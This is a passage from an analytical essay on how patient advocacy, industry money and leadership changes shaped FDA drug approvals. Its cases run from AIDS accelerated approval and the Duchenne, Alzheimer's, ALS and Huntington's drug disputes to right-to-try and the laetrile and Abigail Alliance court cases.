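Drug manufacturers then persuaded the FDA to extend the 1988 rule from life-threatening diseases to severely debilitating ones, such as rheumatoid arthritis. They also defeated a proposal to make follow-up studies compulsory. In 1991 the FDA wanted to limit accelerated approval to life-threatening diseases that had no other treatment. Companies lobbied for it to cover "serious" diseases too, according to Jeffrey Nesbit, who was chief of staff to the FDA commissioner at the time.

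Cancer drugs came under the rule in a similar way. In 1985 the FDA's outside experts advised that a drug should not be approved just for shrinking tumours, because in many cancers this did not reliably mean longer life. A committee set up under Bush recommended the opposite in 1990, and the Clinton administration later directed the agency to accept tumour shrinkage for accelerated approval. Davis and Abraham found little sign that cancer patients had asked for this.

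Britain and Sweden cut their drug approval times by more than half between 1989 and 1993, and Germany halved its own by 1996. Davis and Abraham found no evidence that patients drove the changes in Britain or Sweden, and little evidence that they did in Germany. American reviews would therefore probably have become faster even without ACT UP. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, lists AIDS activists among those whose complaints led to the user-fee law, but the industry and the FDA negotiated its terms largely without patient groups.

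The European reforms, however, concerned the speed of review, so they are less informative about access before approval and surrogate endpoints, where the activists' influence is clearest. Drug companies at first feared that the 1987 access programme would distract the FDA from ordinary approvals, while activists campaigned for the parallel track and for approval based on CD4 counts. The activists also gave deregulation a moral force it had lacked. One of the great regrets of Gonsalves's life is that the slogan "the FDA is killing us" was so useful to politicians and companies that had wanted weaker rules for years.

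In a July 2002 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for the influence of patients across many diseases. Carpenter modelled each review as a decision about when to stop. The longer the FDA studies a drug, the more it learns, but waiting hurts the agency politically, especially if the patients are well organised or in the news. To test this, Carpenter compared review times for several hundred drugs with the number and wealth of the patient groups for each disease and with the disease's press coverage. Approval came sooner when the richest group had more money and when the disease got more coverage. The number of groups also mattered, but its effect was not steady.

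*Prying the lid off the FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2002) reports that arthritis drugs won approval faster than asthma drugs, even though asthma causes more deaths and hospital stays. Carpenter attributed this to arthritis patients, who tend to be older, richer and more politically active. Drugs for diseases that involved more time in hospital also won approval faster, so severity mattered too. The study cannot prove that lobbying caused the difference, because diseases with rich patient groups may differ in other ways, such as how easily a trial can measure improvement. If Carpenter is right, though, patients with the greatest need will not necessarily get the fastest reviews.

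### Activists who asked for more evidence

AZT itself gave activists a reason to doubt quick approvals. Concorde, a British and French trial that began in 1988, tested the drug in people who had HIV but no symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,749 people to take AZT immediately or wait until they became ill. CD4 counts were higher in the group that started immediately. But according to the full results, published in *The Lancet* in 1994, 92 percent of that group were alive after three years, compared with 94 percent of those who had waited. That difference could easily be due to chance. Roughly 18 percent of each group had developed AIDS or died.

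So a drug could improve the surrogate that activists had fought for without helping the people who took it. Davis and Abraham still judge that CD4 counts proved a reasonable guide to survival with AIDS, but the Concorde trial suggests that they poorly predicted the benefit of a weak drug taken early.

The access programmes had also left questions open. Mark Harrington was a leader of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which members of ACT UP had founded in 1992 to concentrate on research. In TAG's *Access versus Answers*, written in 1996, he looked back on the decision to give ddI to 16,000 people outside the trials. It took three years to learn that the drug had a modest benefit and occasionally fatal side effects. Harrington argued that a much larger trial could have given the same people the drug and produced an answer within six months.

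TAG tried to apply this lesson to saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, a type of drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to reproduce. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* reports that in a six-month trial, patients who took saquinavir with older drugs had somewhat less virus in their blood and CD4 counts 25 to 50 higher. Roche, which made the drug, prepared to apply for accelerated approval. In June 1994 Harrington, Gonsalves and other activists asked the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, not to invite the application yet.

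Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* described a "deadly double bind" for patients offered a drug that nobody had tested properly. Patients who refused it might lose years of life if it worked, while those who took it would waste time and money, and might die sooner, if it didn't. The letter also warned that researchers would feel ethically bound to compare every later protease inhibitor with saquinavir, even though nobody had shown that saquinavir helped.

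TAG proposed a trial of 18,000 people to find out whether adding a protease inhibitor to ordinary treatment delayed AIDS or death. The proposal alarmed many other people with HIV, who feared losing access to a promising drug. TAG was still willing to support accelerated approval on four conditions, which Harrington (1995) restated in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir*: trials measuring illness and survival had to be well under way, controlled studies had to show good results on CD4 counts and viral load, the drug had to be acceptably safe, and the company had to offer expanded access.

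The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995, and within four months it had approved two stronger protease inhibitors, ritonavir and indinavir. Combined with older drugs, they made HIV treatable for many patients. Waiting longer for saquinavir would probably have caused few additional deaths, because the body absorbed very little of the original form, but a long delay for the next two would have caused a great many. In 1994 nobody could be sure which drugs would matter. But researchers could get better evidence without waiting years. A trial of ritonavir in about 1,100 people with advanced disease had shown a reduction in deaths within roughly half a year.

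Gonsalves now makes the same case against patient groups for other diseases. He writes that they cite ACT UP when they call for faster approval, but forget that its activists came to want "access AND answers". He mainly criticizes the Promising Pathway Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs with less early evidence than accelerated approval requires. The companies would then have up to eight years to supply more evidence, some of it from patient registries rather than controlled trials. Gonsalves objects that permission to sell is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials. He also accuses some groups of colluding with drug companies.

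Supporters of such bills answer that people with fast-moving fatal diseases will be dead before the trials end. Gonsalves accepts that these patients cannot wait, and would revive large programmes like the parallel track, in which patients get the drug free while the trials continue. But this plan depends on the companies, which often say they cannot afford to give drugs away. The Alzheimer's Association, which Gonsalves criticises for backing the disputed drug aducanumab, argued instead in 2021 that the first drug of a new kind draws investment into the field and leads to better ones. That may sometimes be true, but TAG's point about saquinavir also applies, since a weak first drug can become the standard against which researchers test the next.

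Patient groups also disagree with one another. The National Organization for Rare Disorders opposed the Promising Pathway Act because it "would lower FDA's approval standards", and the National Breast Cancer Coalition wants drugs judged on outcomes that matter to patients, not on unvalidated surrogate endpoints.

### The record of accelerated approval

HIV was a favourable first case for accelerated approval, because patients soon had better drugs and trials could give clear answers fairly quickly. Most accelerated approvals since then have been for cancer drugs, including 83 percent of those granted between 2012 and 2021.

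*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use and with at least five years of follow-up. In 20 of them (43 percent), the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 it showed neither, and the other seven still had no result after a median of 6.3 years.

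The FDA nevertheless gave full approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine got it without evidence of either benefit. Of all 48 conversions to full approval that Liu and colleagues studied, 29 relied on surrogate measures, most often the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. The FDA fully approved one drug although its confirmatory trial had failed. Cliff explained in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that once the FDA grants full approval, it has much less power to make a company finish further trials, and withdrawing the drug becomes harder.

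Some of the drugs that showed no benefit in these results may still have helped patients. Some trials are too small to detect a modest gain in survival, and patients in the comparison group may take the new drug after their cancer grows, which hides some of its effect. Patients may also value a longer period without tumour growth. But after five years, the public still could not tell which of these drugs prolonged life.

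*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, with 166 cancer approvals between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had led to full approval, after a median of 3.1 years. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 30, after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still unresolved. Only a third of the 102 fully approved drugs had a proven effect on survival. Those drugs won full approval sooner, after about 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest, so a long wait for results may be a sign that a drug won't be shown to improve survival.

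Taking the drugs during these years did extend some patients' lives. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who received drugs for 90 uses before the FDA had made a final decision. They estimated that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or around five months each on average. But more than half of the patients took drugs with no proven survival benefit, and just three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68 percent of the gain.

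The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. The figure was $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These model estimates leave out side effects and quality of life, but they are still a fair test of the patient's gamble from the previous section. On average, the gamble lengthened lives, though mainly because of a few very good drugs that nobody could identify with certainty beforehand.

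About 30,000 of the Medicare patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the companies later withdrew. *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* (Karas, 2025) proposes a fund to compensate patients harmed by such drugs, modelled on the US fund for vaccine injuries. User fees and the makers of withdrawn drugs would finance it. Patients would still take the risk, but the companies that profited from early sales would bear part of the loss.

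### Raising the threshold again

Congress tightened the pathway in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, much as TAG had demanded in 1994. The agency must also specify the conditions of the trial, which can include a target date for finishing it. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials had already begun reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years, against 5.6 years for the others. But the new rule may not save that much time, because companies may start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed.

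The law also made withdrawal quicker. The best-known case under the old procedure is that of Avastin, which the FDA approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival. In December 2010 the agency moved to withdraw that approval, but the manufacturer objected, and patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive testified at a public hearing. The FDA did not revoke the approval until November 2011.

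Under the new law, a company can still appeal in writing, meet the commissioner or a deputy, and ask for an advisory committee. If the company fails to carry out its trial properly, the law allows the government to withdraw the drug but doesn't require it to.

Such fights are hard to avoid, because once a drug is on sale, patients depend on it and a company earns money from it. A stricter rule would mostly protect future patients, who don't yet know they will need the drug. The user-fee law shows how this imbalance can affect the rules. It must be renewed every five years, and at the first renewal, in 1997, the industry won a shorter deadline for standard drugs, ten months instead of twelve, although patient and consumer groups saw no public health reason for it.

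Even so, the FDA had begun to act faster before Congress stepped in. Across the 2013–2017 approvals that Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. In non-binding draft guidance in 2023, the agency also told cancer drug companies that it preferred randomised trials for accelerated approval. It is therefore harder now for a drug to stay on the market without proof that it works, but the legal standard for accelerated approval has not changed since 1992.

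## How pressure decides the fate of a single drug

Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a particular drug meets the standard for accelerated approval. Campaigns over single drugs try to settle that disagreement in the patients' favour. These campaigns need much less than the AIDS activists did, because no rule has to change. A few officials have to decide one application, usually by a publicly known date.

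Those officials work in a hierarchy. A team of doctors, statisticians and other scientists reviews the data, and an office director usually makes the decision. The director of their centre can overrule both. The FDA has one centre for ordinary drugs and another for vaccines, cell therapies and gene therapies. The commissioner, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, oversees the centres, and Congress sets the agency's budget. A letter from a senator is therefore more likely to worry the commissioner than to worry the statistician who has read the trial data.

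Patients reach the agency most directly at advisory committee meetings. Their testimony is good evidence of what a disease is like and what risks people would accept, but poor evidence that a drug works. Patients who think the drug helped them are more likely to attend, and those who got worse may be too ill to travel.

The FDA doesn't usually give way. Audrey Zhang and colleagues reported in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2019 that the agency had gone against its committees in 22 percent of the cases they studied, and in three-quarters of those the agency was the stricter of the two. The best-known patient campaigns are therefore not typical of FDA decisions:

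| Drug and disease | Main evidence | Committee vote | Result at the FDA | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen, Duchenne | 12 boys, compared mostly with an external control | 7–6 against | Accelerated approval, 2016 | Confirmatory trial missed its 2021 deadline |
| Aducanumab, Alzheimer's | Two trials of about 1,640 people each, one positive and one negative | 10–0 against, one uncertain | Accelerated approval, 2021 | Company dropped it in 2024 |
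| Relyvrio, ALS | One positive trial of 137 people | 6–4 against, then 7–2 in favour | Full approval, 2022 | Company withdrew it in 2024 after a trial of 664 people failed |
| NurOwn, ALS | One negative trial of about 190 people | 17–1 against, one abstention | Company withdrew its application, 2023 | Company agreed the design of a new trial with the FDA in 2024 |
| Elevidys, Duchenne | 41 boys, with no clear effect on movement | 8–6 in favour | Accelerated approval, 2023; wider approval, 2024 | Two deaths from liver failure; FDA narrowed its use in 2025 |

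### Eteplirsen and the drugs that followed it

Boys with Duchenne cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Eteplirsen, a drug from the American company Sarepta, makes cells skip part of the faulty gene so they can produce a shortened form of the protein. About 13 percent of patients have mutations the drug is designed for.

In the main trial, eight boys took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks. Then all 12 took the drug, and Sarepta compared their walking over the next few years with that of untreated boys from patient registries. The treated boys did better. But how far a boy walks in six minutes depends partly on how hard he tries, and a boy who believes in his treatment may try harder than an untreated boy in a registry.

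More than fifty people spoke in the public session of the committee's April 2016 meeting, almost all in favour of approval. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, reminded the committee how serious it would be to reject a working drug for such a disease. The members still voted against the drug, though the margin was only one vote on whether the dystrophin data could support accelerated approval.

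That September, Woodcock approved eteplirsen over the reviewers' objections, using dystrophin as the surrogate endpoint. In muscle samples from 12 boys in a later study, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of the normal level after 48 weeks. Ellis Unger, the office director Woodcock had overruled, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". According to the FDA board that heard the dispute, Woodcock had also warned that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Califf deferred to Woodcock.

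The reviewers had heard the same families as Woodcock, so testimony alone cannot explain the approval. The approval also required a senior official who worried more than the reviewers did about withholding a good drug. The campaign probably made an unusual decision easier to defend and a refusal harder to make.

Eteplirsen then served as a precedent. In August 2019 the FDA rejected golodirsen, a Sarepta drug that works the same way on a different part of the gene, because of the risk of infection and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and in December the agency approved the drug because it raised dystrophin to about 1 percent of normal. It would have been awkward for the FDA to tell these boys' families that 1 percent was too little after accepting less than half that from eteplirsen. By early 2021, two more drugs of this type had won accelerated approval based on dystrophin levels. In November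 2025 Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial for golodirsen and one of the others had missed its main goal.

### Company money and patient groups

Companies pay for part of this advocacy. In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient organisations. They found that at least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on the board.

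That doesn't mean the companies dictate what the groups say. In a survey of patient groups that Susannah Rose and colleagues published the same year, two-thirds took industry money, but only about 12 percent of those got more than half of their income from it. About 8 percent of groups reported pressure to adopt a donor's position. People may be slow to admit or even notice such pressure, but money can also matter without it. Parents of a boy with Duchenne don't need payment to want a Duchenne drug. A company can support the groups that already agree with it, which can then afford staff, travel and lobbyists, while a group that wants stricter trials has no comparable sponsor.

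Patient groups can also fund the drugs they campaign for. The ALS Association put $2.2 million into developing Relyvrio, much of it from the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising craze in which people filmed themselves being soaked with cold water. It then campaigned for the drug's approval. Its members had reason to want an ALS drug anyway, but an organisation will find it hard to judge a drug impartially after spending its donors' money on it.

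### Aducanumab and Relyvrio

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its large trials of the drug because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, the company announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the higher dose in that trial declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the higher dose did no better than placebo.

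No member of the advisory committee would accept the positive trial of aducanumab as the main evidence that the drug worked. FDA staff had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint. Seven months later the agency approved the drug on that basis, and three committee members resigned.

The Alzheimer's Association campaigned hard for the drug. Biogen was one of its donors, although the association said that all industry money came to less than 1 percent of its income. But Biogen had more direct access to the FDA. Two House committees investigated the approval and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the company and the agency in a year. They called the process "rife with irregularities". The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the agency's advisory committee. Patients' wishes gave the FDA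 a public reason to be flexible, but Biogen's access to its staff probably mattered more.

Few patients received aducanumab after its approval. Medicare would pay for it only within trials because it was worried about the weak evidence and about swelling and bleeding in the brain. Biogen abandoned the drug and its confirmatory trial in January 2024.

The precedent still helped the next drug. In January 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, because it removed the protein. Lecanemab's large trial had already shown 27 percent less decline than placebo, and full approval followed in July. That trial had begun in 2019, two years before the FDA approved aducanumab, so the aducanumab approval cannot have been the reason for starting it. Lecanemab therefore gives only limited support to the argument that a weak first drug opens the way for better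 ones.

Relyvrio's evidence was thin but less contradictory. Amylyx, the small company that made it, tested it in 137 people with ALS for 24 weeks. Patients on the drug ended about 2.3 points higher on a 48-point scale of daily function than those on placebo, a difference that just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The committee voted against the drug in March 2022. ALS groups kept campaigning, Amylyx submitted further analyses, and the FDA called a rare second meeting in September.

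Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, asked the company whether it would withdraw Relyvrio if a larger trial, already under way, failed. A co-chief executive promised that it would. The promise was not legally binding, but it made a vote in favour less risky, because a mistaken approval might last only about two years. The committee changed its mind, and the FDA approved the drug later that month.

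The larger trial found no benefit, and Amylyx withdrew Relyvrio in April 2024, as it had promised. The drug had brought in $381 million in 2023 alone, at a list price of about $158,000 a year. Patients or their insurers had paid for a drug that almost certainly did nothing for the people who took it. But the public learned this quickly, because the larger trial was already enrolling before approval. The campaign seems to have made a real difference by helping to keep the question of approval open between March and September, when the agency could have waited for the trial.

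### Drugs that advocates could not save

People with ALS also campaigned for NurOwn, a treatment from the company BrainStorm that uses stem cells from the patient's own bone marrow. Some patients said it had restored abilities they had lost. In BrainStorm's trial, 33 percent of treated patients met the target for slower decline, compared with 28 percent on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

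In March 2021, the FDA stated publicly that the data did not support NurOwn, an unusual step for the agency. When BrainStorm applied anyway, the FDA refused to accept the application. The company then used a procedure that forces a review over the FDA's objection, and patients got their public hearing in September 2023. The committee voted 17–1 against the treatment, and BrainStorm withdrew the application within weeks.

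Duchenne families had also asked the FDA to approve drisapersen, a drug designed to make cells skip the same part of the gene as eteplirsen. But its maker's placebo-controlled trial of 186 boys had shown no clear improvement in walking, and the drug had serious side effects. The FDA rejected it in January 2016, eight months before approving eteplirsen.

Relyvrio and NurOwn were developed for the same disease and had many of the same supporters. The same was true of eteplirsen and drisapersen. In both pairs, the drug that was not approved had failed a larger trial. Pressure therefore seems to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, and much less when the result is clearly negative.

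That may give a company with a popular drug of doubtful value an incentive to run a small trial instead of a large one. If Sarepta had tested eteplirsen in 186 boys before applying, it might have received a clear no.

### Elevidys

Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, is a gene therapy that costs $3.2 million and is given as a single infusion. It delivers instructions for making a miniature form of dystrophin. In a placebo-controlled trial of 41 boys aged four to seven, it did not clearly improve movement overall, although the youngest boys seemed to benefit. FDA reviewers opposed approval, but Peter Marks, the director of the agency's biologics centre, overruled them in June 2023. He approved Elevidys for boys aged four and five, with the miniature dystrophin as the surrogate endpoint.

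Marks's centre turned away NurOwn that same year, so a lenient official was not enough by himself to get a drug approved. NurOwn had no surrogate endpoint that the agency would accept, and its completed trial had failed.

Then a larger trial of Elevidys, with 125 boys, missed its main goal too. The treated boys scored 0.65 points better than the placebo group on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could have been due to chance, but they did somewhat better on secondary measures such as the time to stand up. Marks cited those measures when he overruled his staff again in June 2024. The FDA gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Families had wanted this broader approval because the first one had left out most boys with the disease.

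In 2025 Sarepta reported that two boys, aged 16 and 15, had died of acute liver failure after treatment. Neither could walk, so both belonged to the group that Marks had added. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older boys receive much more of the virus that carries the gene. A 51-year-old man also died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy for another muscle disease.

Marks had left the FDA in the spring under pressure from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The new director of the biologics centre was Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who had long criticised approvals based on weak evidence. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company at first refused, then agreed to pause shipments from 22 July. Families protested, and conservative commentators attacked Prasad. On 28 July the FDA said that shipments could resume for boys who could walk. Prasad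 resigned the next day and returned to the job within two weeks.

Apart from the protests, the agency had a medical reason for the reversal. It had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and concluded that the treatment had not caused it. Both of the liver deaths were in boys who couldn't walk, so the risk looked lower for those who could. Still, the speed of the change suggests that politics played a part. In November 2025 the FDA narrowed the 2024 approval, removing patients who could not walk from the label and adding its strongest warning about liver failure.

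### AMT-130: an agreement and its reversal

In the Huntington's case, the FDA first encouraged the company. uniQure and the agency agreed on a route to approval in December 2024, according to NeurologyLive (2025), and uniQure understood this to mean that a comparison with an external control could be the main evidence. A senior FDA official later accused the company of lying about its earlier dealings with the agency, according to AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands*. The full record of their meetings is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

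The trials were small. uniQure (2026) described them when it announced the application: an American study that randomly assigned 26 patients to a low dose, a high dose or sham surgery, and a European study in which all 13 patients knew they were getting the treatment. Only 12 of the 17 high-dose patients had reached three years of follow-up when the company announced its result in September 2025.

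The 75 percent figure comes from a rating scale that combines movement, thinking and daily function. After three years, high-dose patients had lost an average of 0.38 points, 75 percent less than the 1.52 points lost in the external control. uniQure built the control with propensity scores, which match treated patients to untreated ones with similar recorded characteristics, but matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences. For example, the first patients had more tissue left in the part of the brain that surgeons inject than patients in a later group did. If the untreated patients also had less, they might have declined faster for that reason alone.

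In *Uniqure reports that AMT-130 slows Huntington's disease* (2025), a researcher who works on another fatal brain disease found the result more convincing than not. High-dose patients did much better than low-dose patients, who had undergone the same surgery and had as much reason to hope. A protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells was 8 percent below its starting level, while a leading specialist would have expected it to rise by 35 to 40 percent. But uniQure had not shown results for the patients who had sham surgery, or any measurement of whether the treatment lowered the harmful protein in the brain. An earlier drug, tominersen, lowered that protein, but patients who took it did worse than those on placebo.

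The FDA told uniQure at a meeting on 29 October 2025 that it no longer expected the data to be enough, and the news became public in early November. In the new year, Prasad's centre asked for a trial with sham surgery. On 5 March 2026 a senior official, speaking anonymously, told reporters, "We have a failed product here", as Erman and Singh reported for Reuters. The official called the sham comparison "stone cold negative" and did not dispute the 75 percent figure, but questioned whether the untreated patients were "a fair comparator". Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* explains that people in a database have no placebo effect, while people who have just had brain surgery expect to improve.

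The objection to the external control is serious. But "stone cold negative" overstates the result of the sham comparison, which involved 10 sham patients and ended after a year. If untreated patients lose about 1.5 points in three years, they lose perhaps half a point in the first. Even a drug that slowed the disease by 75 percent would then produce a difference of less than 0.4 points. Groups this small could easily miss that difference, so the sham data are compatible with either a useless drug or a very good one.

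The two sides even disagreed about what the sham operation would involve. uniQure's chief medical officer said that surgeons would have to drill superficially into the skulls of patients under long anaesthesia, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pressure builds as back-and-forth between uniQure and FDA intensifies*. BioSpace quoted the FDA official as saying that "one to three nicks" in the scalp would do. The Huntington's Disease Society of America saw the wait as the main harm. Erman and Singh quote its objection that two years in a control group is a period of "active, irreversible neurodegeneration", after which a patient may be too ill to benefit.

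### The campaign and the change of leadership

Families organised within weeks of the November reversal. By early December, more than 41,000 people had signed a petition and the main Huntington's organisations were campaigning together, according to HDBuzz's *UniQure Receives FDA Meeting Minutes on AMT-130 While Community Support Remains Strong*. The FDA still repeated its objections at a meeting in January and took a firmer position in March.

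Prasad announced his resignation on 6 March, the day after the press call, and left the following month. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner on 12 May. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) reported that rare-disease rejections were one of several controversies around Makary, and the FDA's drug centre had gone through four directors in a year. But President Trump's reported complaints concerned fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes and the abortion pill, according to *Makary resigns, with Diamantas named as acting FDA commissioner* (Beaney, 2026). HealthDay's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Trump Pressure* quotes a biotechnology hedge fund manager who held Makary accountable for Prasad's "poor" leadership.

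When the FDA reversed itself in June, it accepted the same three-year data it had turned down in November, so new evidence cannot explain the change. HDBuzz's *The Other Shoe Drops* mentions both the campaign and the changes of leadership, and says the agency's motive is unclear. The timing points more to the change of leadership, because months of petitions had achieved little while Makary and Prasad were in charge. But the campaign had made this drug an obvious choice for new officials looking for decisions that would please Congress, patients and investors at once.

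### The four-year results

uniQure applied for approval in the United States and Britain on 2 September 2026. Four weeks later it published results that were not part of the application. After four years, the 12 high-dose patients had declined 44 percent less than the external control, uniQure (2026) reported, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The company's shares fell 55 percent before the market opened, according to Reuters' *UniQure’s Huntington’s therapy fails to significantly slow disease progression, shares plunge*.

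uniQure blames the control group. By the fourth year, 53 percent of the data on the matched untreated patients were missing, and the company found that those who dropped out had been declining faster than those who stayed. The remaining patients would then look healthier than untreated patients really are, and the drug would look worse. This is plausible. When uniQure used its older control group instead, the slowing came out at 54 percent and was significant.

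But both analyses used the same treated patients. Whether their result counted as significant depended on which untreated patients uniQure compared them with, and the company chose the more favourable set after seeing the data. The FDA official had complained about something similar in March.

Other results held up better. On a separate scale of everyday function, which covers tasks such as working and handling money, the treated patients had declined 61 percent less than the control. High-dose patients also still did much better than low-dose patients on the combined scale, losing an average of 0.91 points compared with 1.94. With 12 people in each group, that difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Three more high-dose patients had by then reached three years, and the three-year estimate rose slightly, to 80 percent.

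Five high-dose patients had serious treatment-related inflammation of the nervous system, and all recovered. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* calls the results positive overall but advises caution about the 44 percent figure because so few people have been followed for that long.

These numbers also bear on Jeffrey Singer's argument in Reason that the FDA should not keep the drug from informed patients. A patient considering the brain surgery in September 2025 would have heard an estimate of 75 percent. A year later, the estimates were 80 percent at three years and 44 or 54 percent at four, and there was a dispute about which control group to use. Surgery might be a reasonable choice on any of these figures, especially for someone who is declining fast. But patients can only be as well informed as the trials allow, and the uncertainty about the benefit became clear only after the disputed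 comparison and another year of follow-up.

The FDA gave the application priority review in November, which shortens the usual timetable by four months. The target date for a decision is 1 May 2027, and who runs the agency then may matter as much as before. Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination as commissioner in mid-November, and on 30 November the administration made Sara Brenner the second acting head since Makary left. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) reports that Brenner delayed a COVID-19 vaccine in 2025 but also helped run a programme that sped up drugs the administration favoured. An acting head can typically serve 210 days, so Brenner could still be in charge in May.

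uniQure expects to start screening patients for the confirmatory trial before the end of 2026. About 200 people will take part, two-thirds of them on AMT-130 and the rest on ordinary care, and the main measure will be the scale of everyday function, according to HDBuzz. There will be no sham surgery. That spares the control group an operation, but everyone will know who had the treatment, so the FDA's worry about the placebo effect will remain. An approval in May could also make the trial hard to fill.

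## Right-to-try laws as a way round the regulator

A campaign for a single drug still leaves the decision to the FDA, but right-to-try laws remove the agency from it. Patients went to court for the freedom to bypass the agency long before Congress granted it.

### Laetrile and the Supreme Court

Laetrile is a form of amygdalin, a substance in apricot pits that can release cyanide in the body. Promoters sold it as a cancer cure, and by 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Laetrile/Amygdalin (PDQ®)*. In 1970 the FDA allowed a trial and then withdrew permission, partly because animal studies suggested the drug would not work. Supporters concluded that the government was suppressing a cure.

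Sharfstein (2017), a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, describes laetrile as one in a long line of remedies that spread through patients' stories. In 1965 the agency took the promoter of an earlier remedy to court. Nearly 200 witnesses testified over eight months, many of them about miraculous cures, and the promoter was acquitted. State legislators heard similar stories about laetrile. By 1979 seventeen states had legalised its use and fourteen had rejected bills to do so. But a state could lift only its own penalties, and federal law still prohibited shipping an unapproved drug across state lines.

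In 1975, cancer patient Juanita Stowe and her husband sued to stop the government from blocking those shipments. She died during the case, and other patients, including Glen Rutherford, took it over. A federal appeals court agreed with them that "safety" and "effectiveness" have no sensible meaning for terminally ill cancer patients.

In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had made no exception for the dying. Some supporters of the 1938 drug law had specifically wanted to protect people with fatal diseases from fraudulent cures. The Court also held that the words "safe" and "effective" still have meaning for dying patients. A drug can be effective without curing anyone if it prolongs life or relieves pain as its maker claims, and it is unsafe if the possible benefit does not justify the risk. Nobody had shown that laetrile had any benefit.

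The justices also doubted that doctors could tell who was terminally ill. They cited a cancer specialist's view that "a patient can be said to be terminal only after he dies", because some critically ill people respond to standard treatment. A patient who gives up that treatment for a useless drug may lose years of life rather than months. The appeals court's reasoning would also have exempted every other remedy from regulation, and sellers had already sold cancer patients peat moss and a paste made with Limburger cheese.

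The Supreme Court ruled only on what the statute meant and sent the patients' constitutional argument back to the appeals court, which rejected it in 1980. Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1982) later reported in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* that the drug had not cured patients, stabilised their cancer, eased their symptoms or lengthened their lives. Several patients had signs of cyanide poisoning or nearly lethal levels of cyanide in their blood.

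### The Abigail Alliance case

Frank Burroughs revived the constitutional argument, this time for much better drugs. His daughter Abigail had died of cancer after failing to get an investigational drug, and he led a group named after her, the Abigail Alliance. It wanted companies to be allowed to sell terminally ill patients any drug that had completed phase 1 and that the FDA considered safe enough for larger trials. The agency refused in 2003, objecting that the plan gave "almost total weight to the goal of early availability", and the Alliance sued.

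Two of three appeals judges accepted the Abigail Alliance's argument in 2006. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, and ruled against the patients by eight votes to two in 2007.

The Constitution does not mention medicines, so the Alliance had to show that the right it claimed was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". It argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked. The majority replied that American governments had regulated drugs since a Virginia law of 1736, and that a drug that has only completed phase 1 is not yet known to be safe, because the later phases also test safety. It added that a lack of past regulation does not create a right. Speed limits, for example, are also fairly recent, but nobody has a constitutional right to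 drive as fast as they like.

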